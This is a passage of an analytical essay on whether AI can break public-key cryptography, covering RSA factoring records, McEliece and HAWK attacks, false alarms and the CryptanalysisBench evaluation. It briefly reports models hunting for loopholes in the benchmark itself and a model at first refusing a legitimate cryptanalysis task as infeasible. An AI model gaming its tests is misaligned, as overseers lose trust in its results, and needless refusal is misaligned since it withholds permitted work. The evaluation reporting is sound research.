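Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would be just as damaging to RSA and Diffie–Hellman if anyone had a large enough quantum computer. It efficiently solves factoring and discrete logarithms, including the elliptic-curve version, so it threatens all of Barak's older family of schemes, and longer keys are no real defence. AES is much less vulnerable. The best general quantum attack on it is a faster search, which would cut the work for a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ tries to 2⁶⁴, and users can restore the margin by doubling the key length, as Naked Security explains.

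Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA have fallen. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. Jacobs notes in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that estimates a few years earlier were around 20 million. When Gidney made his estimate, quantum computers had hundreds or thousands of qubits, such as IBM's Condor with 1,121.

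Pimpale lists factoring among the operations that "have already fallen". That is too strong, because no one can yet factor a modern RSA key with any published method. The threat to recorded traffic is real, but it depends on a future machine.

He also compares the present with 1994, when researchers started work on replacements long before anyone could carry out the attack. The comparison supports early preparation. However, Shor's algorithm came with decades of warning because somebody still had to build a quantum computer, whereas a fast factoring method for ordinary computers could be used immediately. Some quantum attacks may never matter in practice. Anthropic's lattice algorithm of November 2026, for example, would need more qubits than the observable universe has atoms, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

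### RSA: slow erosion

RSA has gradually become easier to break since its invention. In 1978 Rivest and colleagues recommended multiplying two 100-digit primes, which produces a number of about 200 digits, or some 660 bits. Numbers of that size can now be factored comfortably. In 2020 a French and American team factored an 829-bit number from an old public challenge. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the calculation took 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

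The record then stood for six years before it was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

In both cases AI coding agents adapted existing software. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes Lu's record. Lu used the same method as the 2020 team, the general number field sieve, and started from the same open-source program. Cognition's Devin agents helped move the heaviest calculations to graphics processors (GPUs) and tune them. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days over roughly two weeks and cost an estimated $414,000. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the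 2020 record, told Scientific American that the 862-bit number should take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit one. Lu estimates that the new code made the main stage about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known earlier work.

These records fall far short of breaking the keys that protect web traffic. Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key has about 74 bits of security. A 2,048-bit key has 38 bits more, so breaking it would take roughly 275 billion times as much work. A 1,024-bit key has about 80 bits, so breaking it would take only 64 times as much work, or something like $26 million at Lu's prices. That figure is very rough, but it is a good reason not to trust 1,024-bit keys with anything valuable.

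Google DeepMind added two further reasons in November 2026, when its AI agents, working with researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, found two weaknesses in RSA at that length. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) summarises both. The first concerns an older format for digital signatures. An attacker who controls about half or more of the data block that the key signs can forge a signature with about 1,600 times less computation than the best earlier attack needed. The second helps an attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length, and cuts the average computation for each additional key by a factor of 30. Neither weakness threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, the current standard.

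One recent attack reaches longer keys, but few attackers can meet its requirements. Researchers in San Diego and at Inria showed how to attack "textbook" RSA, which leaves out the usual padding, with about 2⁹⁰ operations instead of 2¹¹² at 2,048 bits. At 1,024 bits the number falls from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁵. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attacker must first make a device that holds the private key process billions of chosen numbers. Someone who only records traffic can't do that. Some privacy services and hardware security modules use RSA in this form, so their operators need to limit such requests.

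Pimpale mentions none of these results. They offer little support for his claim that a general break could happen, because users can respond to all of them with longer keys, proper padding or limits on access. They fit better with his other claim, that flaws may turn up faster than organisations retire old algorithms.

### McEliece: a shrinking margin

McEliece is a more worrying case than SIKE because cryptographers had trusted it for so long. Robert McEliece proposed it in 1978, a year after RSA. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair garbled digits. The owner of a key chooses a code whose structure makes repairs easy, then publishes a disguised version that looks random. A sender encodes a message with the public version and garbles some digits on purpose. The owner can repair them, but this seems to be extremely hard for anyone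 who doesn't know the structure.

Classic McEliece, the modern version, was in the same group of candidates as SIKE in 2022. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, another code-based scheme, instead. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that NIST cited the size of McEliece's public keys and a lack of demand, and did not question its security. The international standards body ISO adopted Classic McEliece in June 2026.

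Pimpale writes that the scheme had survived nearly fifty years of attacks "unscathed". That is nearly right. No one had come close to a practical attack, but researchers already disputed the scheme's security margin. For the middle of the security levels that McEliece targets, NIST requires that an attack take at least 2²⁰⁷ operations. Heiser (2024), in *McEliece security levels*, pointed to a paper that estimated 2¹⁹¹.

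The August 2026 attack that Pimpale describes is from *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main result is a distinguisher, a method for telling a McEliece public key from random data. A distinguisher does not find the private key or read a message, and the designers of Classic McEliece never claimed that their public keys were indistinguishable from random data. But it shows that the public key does not fully hide its underlying structure, and an attacker who can detect that structure may be able to recover it.

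A quasipolynomial running time for a code of length n is about n raised to a multiple of log n. It grows faster than the running time of an efficient algorithm but far more slowly than an exponential one. When n is 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. If attacks of this kind also recover messages or keys, users would need much longer keys to regain a comfortable security margin, and McEliece's keys are already inconveniently large.

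Ghoshal and colleagues also proposed a way to decrypt messages in quasipolynomial time, but it depends on unproved assumptions. They tested parts of the attack but could not run all of it even on the smallest suitable key. Ivezic reports that they described the computation required as "far beyond practical reach".

Other researchers soon tried to turn the distinguisher into a method for finding private keys. The estimates below cover the five key sizes of Classic McEliece. The first row is for the older approach, which repairs the garbled digits without using any hidden structure.

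| Attack | What the attacker gains | Estimated operations | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older decoding methods | One message | 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ | Cost |
| Ghoshal and colleagues, distinguisher | Recognition of a public key | 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ | 13 to 380 exabytes of memory |
| Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* | The private key | 2¹²⁷ to 2¹⁴⁵ | Assumes that certain tests reveal enough of the key |
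| Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* | The private key | 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ | Unproved assumptions, tested on small keys |

All five of Saarinen's estimates fall below the NIST reference level for the security each key size is supposed to provide. At the middle level, the estimate is 2¹⁴⁵ against the required 2²⁰⁷. Saarinen's method also needs much less memory than the original distinguisher, between about 350 terabytes and 77 petabytes. The estimates in the last three rows all leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which could be enormous for calculations of this size.

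Nobody has recovered a full-size Classic McEliece key or read a message encrypted with one. Even at the lowest estimate, 2⁹⁰ bit operations, the attack would take about 39 years on a machine that performed a billion billion of them a second, not counting time spent on memory. But if Vedenev's assumptions hold at full size, the scheme is far less secure than advertised, and 2⁹⁰ is close enough to feasible that modest further improvements would matter.

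It is still unclear whether the assumptions hold. In August, Apon argued in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (2026) that the equations in the first version of Vedenev's attack overlapped too much to be useful, and that attacking the largest keys would really take more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ operations. In October, Vedenev published a revised attack and wrote that Apon's objections did not apply to it. Vedenev has also solved three small McEliece challenge keys, two of which nobody had solved before. These solutions are better evidence than a cost estimate alone, but the assumptions could hold for small keys and still fail for large ones.

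As far as Saarinen knew when writing *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), the McEliece team had not commented on the distinguisher by mid-August. In June, the team had responded to an earlier attack, estimated to need 2⁶¹⁰ operations, in *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2⁶¹⁰* (Classic McEliece Team, 2026). The team recalled a long series of enthusiastic papers about algebraic attacks, including one from 2002 that called such attacks an important threat to AES. AES has survived, so scepticism is reasonable, but an attack that needs 2⁹⁰ operations would matter if it worked, unlike one that needs 2⁶¹⁰.

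AI played a supporting part in the original paper. According to Ivezic's account of the authors' disclosure, they found the main results by trial and error without AI, after failing to build an unrelated privacy tool. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, improved the cost estimates, drafted some of the proofs and wrote code for the experiments. Pimpale is correct that the authors acknowledged AI assistance with their proof, but a reader could easily conclude that AI found the attack. AI has contributed more to another line of work. Saarinen (2026) credits a language model with the main shortcut in a different attack, which broke several small challenge keys but does not appear to threaten full-size Classic McEliece.

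Pimpale also writes that the August attack brought "the cost of finding the key" below NIST's thresholds. When the attack was first published on 10 August, the estimate was of the work needed to recognise a key, not to find one. His statement was more accurate by the time his essay appeared a month later. Saarinen had posted the first version of his key-recovery estimates on 24 August, and he compares them with an analysis by Ghoshal and colleagues, who had apparently also begun studying key recovery by then. Pimpale calls the estimates preliminary but doesn't mention that they depend on unproved assumptions or that the attack remains impractical.

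### False alarms

In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a version of the noisy-equation problem behind Regev's scheme. The algorithm would not have broken ML-KEM directly, because it worked only when the errors were smaller, relative to the modulus, than they are in ML-KEM. It was still alarming, because a first efficient algorithm often leads to better ones. Eight days later Chen reported that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen did not know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

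A similar scare followed in August 2026. Daniel Simon, whose earlier quantum algorithm had inspired Shor's, published what he described as an efficient quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem, which would have endangered lattice encryption. Saarinen thought two of the lemmas looked wrong and could not fix the algorithm with small changes. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem. The hosts of Security Cryptography Whatever recalled in *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* that the claim had "made everyone freak out for about a week". Simon has since posted a revision, but Gupte and her colleagues have not withdrawn their result.

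A false alarm is weak evidence of whether a scheme is safe. In June 2026 four researchers proposed an efficient attack on the signature scheme HAWK but warned that they had not tested their assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with AI tools and found that one assumption failed. In late July Anthropic published a different attack on HAWK, and the designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's contest.

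The most widely believed false alarm of 2026 was a rumour, unsupported by any paper, that an AI lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. It spread in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces it to a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had heard that labs were withholding a fast factoring method and did not know whether to believe it. An app developer then repeated a version of the rumour on social media, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it too. The papers that Anthropic released on 30 November did not concern RSA. However, Mowshowitz reports that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings that week, so a tally of published attacks may be incomplete.

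### Do the failures say anything about the survivors?

The obvious objection to Pimpale's inference is that contests attract weak candidates and exist to eliminate them. Anyone could enter NIST's contest, and researchers broke 21 of the 69 submissions in the first round. On this view, the number of broken submissions is a poor measure of the security of the schemes that survive. Designers also learn from each failure what to avoid. Matthew Green is optimistic about AI cryptanalysis partly for this reason, and Willison (2026) quotes his hope that the surviving problems will earn real confidence.

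Bernstein's figures weaken the objection but don't refute it. By 2025, researchers had broken a quarter of the 48 schemes that got through the first round unbroken, and ten of the 28 (36%) that NIST picked for the second round in 2019. So surviving a year of expert scrutiny and winning NIST's approval was not much of a guarantee. SIKE, for example, lasted longer than most schemes before it was completely broken. Part of the reason for the higher rate among NIST's picks may be that few people try to break a scheme that has already been eliminated.

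ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST standardised after its contest, have a better record. No published attack breaks either at the parameter sizes in use. This is some evidence that they are secure, but the record is short, and SIKE had also looked sound for years before it was broken.

Counting families is more informative than counting schemes, because schemes that rest on the same mathematics can be broken together. Ivezic lists four main options for post-quantum key agreement. ML-KEM uses lattices with extra symmetry, FrodoKEM uses lattices without it, and Classic McEliece and HQC use codes. The attack on McEliece detects a hidden structure that HQC does not have, so an attack on one need not work on the other. Even so, a user who wants protection against quantum computers is choosing between lattices and codes, which Barak puts in the same family. Losing one weak lattice scheme out of twenty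 in a contest does little harm, but a general attack on lattices would break both the main standard, ML-KEM, and its closest substitute, FrodoKEM.

Every known public-key scheme has mathematical structure, so a successful attack on one will nearly always exploit it, whether or not secure schemes are possible. Shor's algorithm and the attacks on SIKE and McEliece all do this, as Pimpale's suggestion of a common cause would predict. But we would see much the same pattern of failures in Cryptomania, where most proposals could still be insecure.

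Failures of old, well-studied schemes would be harder to dismiss. A contest entry broken after five years may have been a poor design that nobody had examined closely enough. Researchers have been attacking McEliece for 48 years, and many cryptographers recommended it as the conservative choice. If the key-recovery estimates hold at full size, they would support Pimpale's case more than the breaks of SIKE and the other failed contest entries combined.

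## Is AI good at breaking ciphers, and will it keep improving?

AI played only a supporting part in the August 2026 attack on McEliece. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found largely by itself. One weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES.

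HAWK is a signature scheme and AES is a symmetric cipher, so neither result is an attack on public-key encryption. Pimpale expects both kinds of cryptography to survive a general break of public-key encryption. He calls both targets "encryption methods" in AI Frontiers, but HAWK doesn't encrypt anything. The results show what AI can do in cryptanalysis, and they matter for public-key encryption only to the extent that the same skills carry over.

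### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme based on lattices. Its public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and a forger has to find the hidden transformation that removes the disguise. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its contest for additional signature schemes, and HAWK was the only lattice-based one, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Much of the work behind the attack had already been published. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice, meaning a way of mapping the lattice onto itself, could halve the scheme's bits of security. They did not know of a suitable symmetry that an attacker could find, but Mythos Preview found one.

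Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models.

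Anthropic's program attacks HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for cryptanalysts. It recovers a working signing key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The expected number of steps has fallen from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the sizes meant for real use, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that the number of elementary operations falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both are still far too many to carry out, and the attack still takes exponential time.

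The attack on HAWK halves the size of the lattice problem that an attacker has to solve. Accounts of it often say that it cuts HAWK's security in half, but the estimates above, measured in bits, fall by between 28% and 41%.

The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme as a candidate on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the team said that doubling the parameters to repair it would make it uncompetitive.

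Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, but extends well-known tools and applies them more thoroughly than anyone had before. HAWK was also a young scheme. When NIST announced the third round, it described HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge (quoted in John Preuß Mattsson, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). The attack is therefore weaker evidence about problems such as factoring, which people have studied for far longer. But experts had reviewed HAWK in two rounds over two years, and it had been public knowledge for about a year that a single symmetry would be enough to break it.

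### Seven-round AES

AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the safety margin. Mythos Preview worked on the seven-round version. The best comparable attack, from 2013, took about 2⁹⁹ steps. Nasr and Carlini estimate in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the new attack takes around 2⁹⁰, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack, depending on how one counts the steps.

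Nobody could carry out either attack, because the attacker would first have to get somebody to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks of data under the same key. At a billion blocks a second, that would take about 1.3 million billion years. The new attack needs as much data as the old one, so it is no improvement by one common measure, the largest of data, time and memory. Nasr and Carlini also describe a variant that balances the three and improves on the best earlier balance by a factor of about six. The full ten rounds are unaffected, and the best attacks on them still take about a quarter of the work of trying every key.

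Mythos Preview at first refused to work on the problem, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to look for something worth publishing. Three days later it had produced the main idea, which it refined over several more days. It generated about a billion tokens (fragments of words), and the work again cost about $100,000.

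The cryptographer Jon Callas (2026) calls the attack a real result but "not a big deal" in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. He says nobody could have published the result if a human had done the work. He compares the AI to a dog that plays checkers, which is amazing even though the dog always loses. But he expects the AI systems to get better.

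He may be too harsh about the result. Four human specialists also reduced the time and memory that the 2013 attack needs, in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which they submitted on 29 July to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new papers. Their paper contains other techniques, so the comparison isn't exact, but experts evidently thought the problem worth working on. The timing also suggests that the AI was level with the specialists on this problem rather than ahead of them, though it took only about a week and was supervised by people who were not cryptographers.

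Some of Anthropic's less publicised results are larger advances. LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts and 2⁸⁶ steps of work. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs of plaintexts. Anthropic called this work preliminary in July, and neither attack threatens the full version of either cipher.

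### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide than a company's list of successes, which doesn't show how often its models fail. It tested five AI models on 191 cryptographic schemes. Most of the schemes are unsuccessful entries in four NIST contests, and many are post-quantum schemes for public-key encryption. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, but the tests leave little room for favouritism because a program checks whether each attack works.

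In each test, the model gets the scheme's source code and two hours. It can query a separate program that holds the secret key and returns only information that a real attacker might be able to learn. The model then submits an attack script, which the testers run against new secrets. Each model gets two tries at a task and needs to succeed only once.

Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that already had known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, all but a few of which had no known practical attack. The models attempted these at full strength and in three weakened versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

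| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, with 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 85.7 | 95.9 |
| Tier 2, easy | 14.3 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| Tier 2, medium | 9.3 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| Tier 2, hard | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 4.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 15.6 |

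Most of the models' successes had little to do with mathematics. In the two-hour tests, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength. They broke ten through bugs in the designers' sample code, two through gaps in the written specification, and only two through flaws in the design itself.

One of those two was SpoC, a symmetric scheme. Two models independently found that it skips a step when a message is empty, which lets an attacker recover the key with two queries.

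The other was KINDI, which is a form of public-key encryption in Pimpale's sense. Its designers left out a standard safeguard to save time and offered a proof that the scheme was secure without it. Mythos 5 exploited an error in that proof. It could recover the secret key by sending altered messages and observing how the key's owner reacted. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported this flaw before. But the attack gets around the hard mathematical problem instead of solving it, and the safeguard usually prevents attacks of this kind.

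The models may have scored well in Tier 1 partly because they had read about the attacks during training. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included the signature scheme AIMer, because the efficient attack on it came out in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack recovers a secret that somebody has reused with several different public values, and it works with as few as 11 values. Four of the six models tested on AIMer recovered the secret in at least one version of the task, but with simpler methods that needed about 24 values or more. None rediscovered the published method. So the models can work out attacks they haven't read about, but here they fell short of the human experts.

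Progress between generations of models has been fast but uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nine of the 49 tasks in Tier 1, Sonnet 4.6 solved 34, and Sonnet 5 solved 37. Mythos 5 solved 42 in two hours and 47 in sixteen. With the extra time it broke SIKE by carrying out the known attack, which took 8.9 hours. That leaves two tasks unsolved, so Tier 1 can't measure much more progress. The July scores probably also understate what AI could do at the time, because safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests.

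### Learning from attacks that work

Pimpale's first reason to expect further progress is that attacks are easy to check, so AI companies can use reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. A training program would give the model a cipher and some encrypted data, and the model would try many attacks. Another program would run each attack and give a reward of 1 if it recovered the key and 0 if it didn't. The training program would then adjust the model to make the kinds of reasoning that led to rewards more likely, and repeat the process on new problems.

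The checker in CryptanalysisBench already does most of what training a model this way would require. Pimpale doesn't show that any company has done this, but nothing obvious prevents it.

However, a checker rewards any attack that works, including attacks on faulty code. Most of the full-strength successes in CryptanalysisBench came from bugs, and several models spent much of their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test itself. This training might mainly produce models that are good at finding bugs. Those models would still be dangerous, but engineers can fix bugs, and finding them doesn't show whether public-key encryption is possible.

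A bigger problem is that only attacks that run from start to finish are cheap to check. Anyone with a suitable server can test the attack on HAWK-256 in an afternoon. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2⁹⁰ steps, so Nasr and Carlini had to test their AES result indirectly:

- They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and recovered all eight keys they tried.
- They ran it on real seven-round AES but used their knowledge of the key to skip the steps that would take too long. This worked for all 50 keys they tried.
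- They timed the main parts of the attack and calculated how long the whole would take.
- They used the proof checker Lean to verify a mathematical statement about the attack. It was not quite the statement they needed, which they could support only with experiments.

Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a result that the AI had found in a week. Neither was an expert in cryptography, so specialists might have been faster. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have written the paper about ten times faster if a program could have checked the attack without running it.

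Green also thinks the main bottleneck is checking results. In his experience, AI models can produce real results but are even better at producing misleading results that look real. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

How much slow checking weakens Pimpale's argument depends on the kind of attack. An attacker with a practical break of a scheme in use could easily confirm it by reading somebody's messages, so slow checking would do little to protect users. It matters more for the partial results that usually come first, such as the estimates for McEliece, which still depend on unproved assumptions. Researchers build on such results, and a model that receives no reward for them has less to learn from.

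AI companies may find a way around the problem. Fluri and colleagues suggest writing the rules of an attack in a formal language, so that a computer can check a proof that the attack would work. Computers already check proofs in mathematics, including OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. A general break of public-key encryption would itself be a theorem, so checking a proof may be a better way to verify it than testing whether an attack recovers a key.

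### Starting with weaker ciphers

Reinforcement learning doesn't work if the problems are too hard, because it relies on reinforcing whatever the successful attempts did differently. Training can learn from ten successes in a thousand attempts, but if every attempt fails, they all score zero and training can't favor the ones that came closest. Pimpale proposes starting with weakened ciphers and making them harder as the models improve. CryptanalysisBench similarly includes easy, medium and hard versions of the schemes in Tier 2.

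With some ciphers, though, adding one round can make an attack far harder. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on AES take roughly 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. If each step took a billionth of a second, breaking five rounds would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second, six rounds 18 minutes and seven rounds 40 trillion years. Once a model can break six rounds, its trainers therefore have no slightly harder version to train it on, unless they weaken the cipher in some other way.

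Other ways of weakening a cipher can produce a misleading test. Fluri and colleagues used an AI model to design many of the reduced versions, and some contained accidental flaws unrelated to the original scheme. Each model they tested had eight or nine successes that exploited such flaws. Even a genuine attack on a weakened version may use a trick that doesn't work on the full scheme. At the easy level, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by genuine cryptanalysis. At the hard level it broke about eight, and the other models broke roughly one each.

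Public-key schemes suit Pimpale's plan better than AES does, because designers can usually change the key length in small steps, as with the RSA challenge numbers. But breaking short keys suggests that long ones are at risk only if the attack's running time grows slowly with key length. If an attack breaks an 80-bit key in one hour and its running time grows as the sixth power of the key length, a 160-bit key takes 64 hours. If the running time instead doubles with every two extra bits, the 160-bit key takes 125 million years.

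The attack on HAWK is the slow kind, so it runs in a few hours on the smallest version but remains hopeless on the others. An efficient algorithm of the sort Pimpale fears would also work on large keys, and a model could discover it on small ones, where checking takes little compute. Practice on weak ciphers is therefore more useful for finding a catastrophic break, if one exists, than for gradually weakening a scheme that has none.

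### More workers in a small field

Pimpale's third reason is that few people work on cryptanalysis and AI can add a lot of labour. He notes that the ePrint Archive received around 2,300 papers in 2025 and infers that cryptography has only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

The number of papers is about right. The archive numbers its papers in order, and *Simplified Meet-in-the-middle Preimage Attacks on AES-based Hashing* (Degré, Derbez and Schrottenloher, 2025) was number 2,213 when it arrived on 8 December 2025. At that rate, the total for the year would be about 2,360. The HAWK paper was number 1,593 of 2026 when it arrived on 3 August, so this year's total would be about 2,700 if papers keep arriving at the same rate.

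The number of researchers is more of a guess, because many papers have several authors, many authors write several papers a year, and most papers on the archive don't attack anything. The count also leaves out people who work in secret. Green mentions that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, has done substantial unpublished testing of AES, but he agrees with Pimpale that the field is short of people.

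HAWK is the best evidence for the argument from labour. Finding the missing piece meant reading the literature, trying many ideas and persisting with one that looked unpromising, but it did not require a new theory. Anthropic got this done for $100,000 without a lattice expert. At that price, a hundred such projects would cost $10 million, which a government or a large company could afford but few academic groups could.

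However, more labour doesn't always produce new ideas. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke nine more schemes at full strength, but mostly through defects in the code. For about 49 of the 57 weakened versions it newly solved, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and only lacked time to finish the attack. Sixteen hours is much less than Anthropic spent on HAWK, though, so a larger effort might have found more.

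Checking results is slow, which also limits the value of the extra labour. If a hundred AI projects each produced a result like the one on AES, and each result took two people a month to check, checking them all would take one person almost 17 years. Anthropic reports that its researchers spent the vast majority of their time on checking in the months before July. It expects that people will struggle to keep up with AI-generated cryptanalysis, as they already do with AI-generated reports of software bugs. AI can help with checking too, as it did for the McEliece paper, but somebody has to decide whether to trust its check.

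### Does AI need new ideas?

Bruce Schneier, whom Pimpale quotes in support, was more sceptical about AI's mathematical ability a few weeks before the essay appeared. In Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published in August, he and a co-author wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Some of AI's successes, they wrote, such as the result on the Jacobian conjecture, were counterexamples, which are hard to find but easy to check. Others applied known techniques to problems where the experts hadn't thought of using them. They thought no AI had yet developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem, but they expected that AI eventually would, and guessed that it would be "sooner rather than later".

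The attack on HAWK fits this description well, and Green reached much the same conclusion about it. But the general comparison with mathematicians soon looked out of date. Within weeks, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which experienced mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. That result could be called another counterexample, since it shows that solutions expected to stay smooth can break down, but it is harder to describe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that way. In August, Schneier and his co-author could cite only an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis, and a proof made with AI followed in November. Specialists will have to judge whether any of these proofs contains a new theory in the sense Schneier and his co-author meant, but AI is clearly no longer limited to easy targets.

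Even if Schneier and his co-author were right about new theories, an AI that only combines known ideas could find more attacks like those on SIKE and HAWK. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with a theorem from 1997, and the attack on HAWK completed an argument from 2025. The schemes most at risk are those that few people have examined closely. The possibility of more such attacks supports Pimpale's claim that individual schemes may fail faster than engineers can replace them.

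A general break, by contrast, would have to cover every possible way of agreeing on a key in public, and Impagliazzo could not see where a proof of that would start. Such a proof would probably take the kind of theory-building that Schneier and his co-author found missing. CryptanalysisBench can't show whether AI is getting closer to that, because every task in it is an attack on one particular scheme.

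## Has AI mathematics weakened the assumptions or strengthened them?

In AI Frontiers, Pimpale writes that we should prepare for Minicrypt if AI models discover "efficient algorithms for problems we previously assumed were hard". Several theorems from the three months since the essay appeared seem to fit that description. In October 2026 AI models disproved several well-known conjectures about how hard certain problems are, and in November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM. Other AI proofs from the same year show that certain problems are hard. Most of these results don't apply to any scheme in use. The lattice algorithm does, but it is far too slow to be practical at real key sizes.

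### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The October result that drew the most attention concerns a puzzle called 3SAT. It consists of n switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find a setting that meets every condition, or show that none exists. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and cleverer methods had reduced this to roughly 2^(0.39n). Every problem in NP can be rewritten as a 3SAT puzzle, including finding somebody's secret key.

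In 1999, four years after his paper on the five worlds, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(εn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers might lower the constant from 0.39 to 0.1 or 0.01, but they could not get it below some limit greater than zero.

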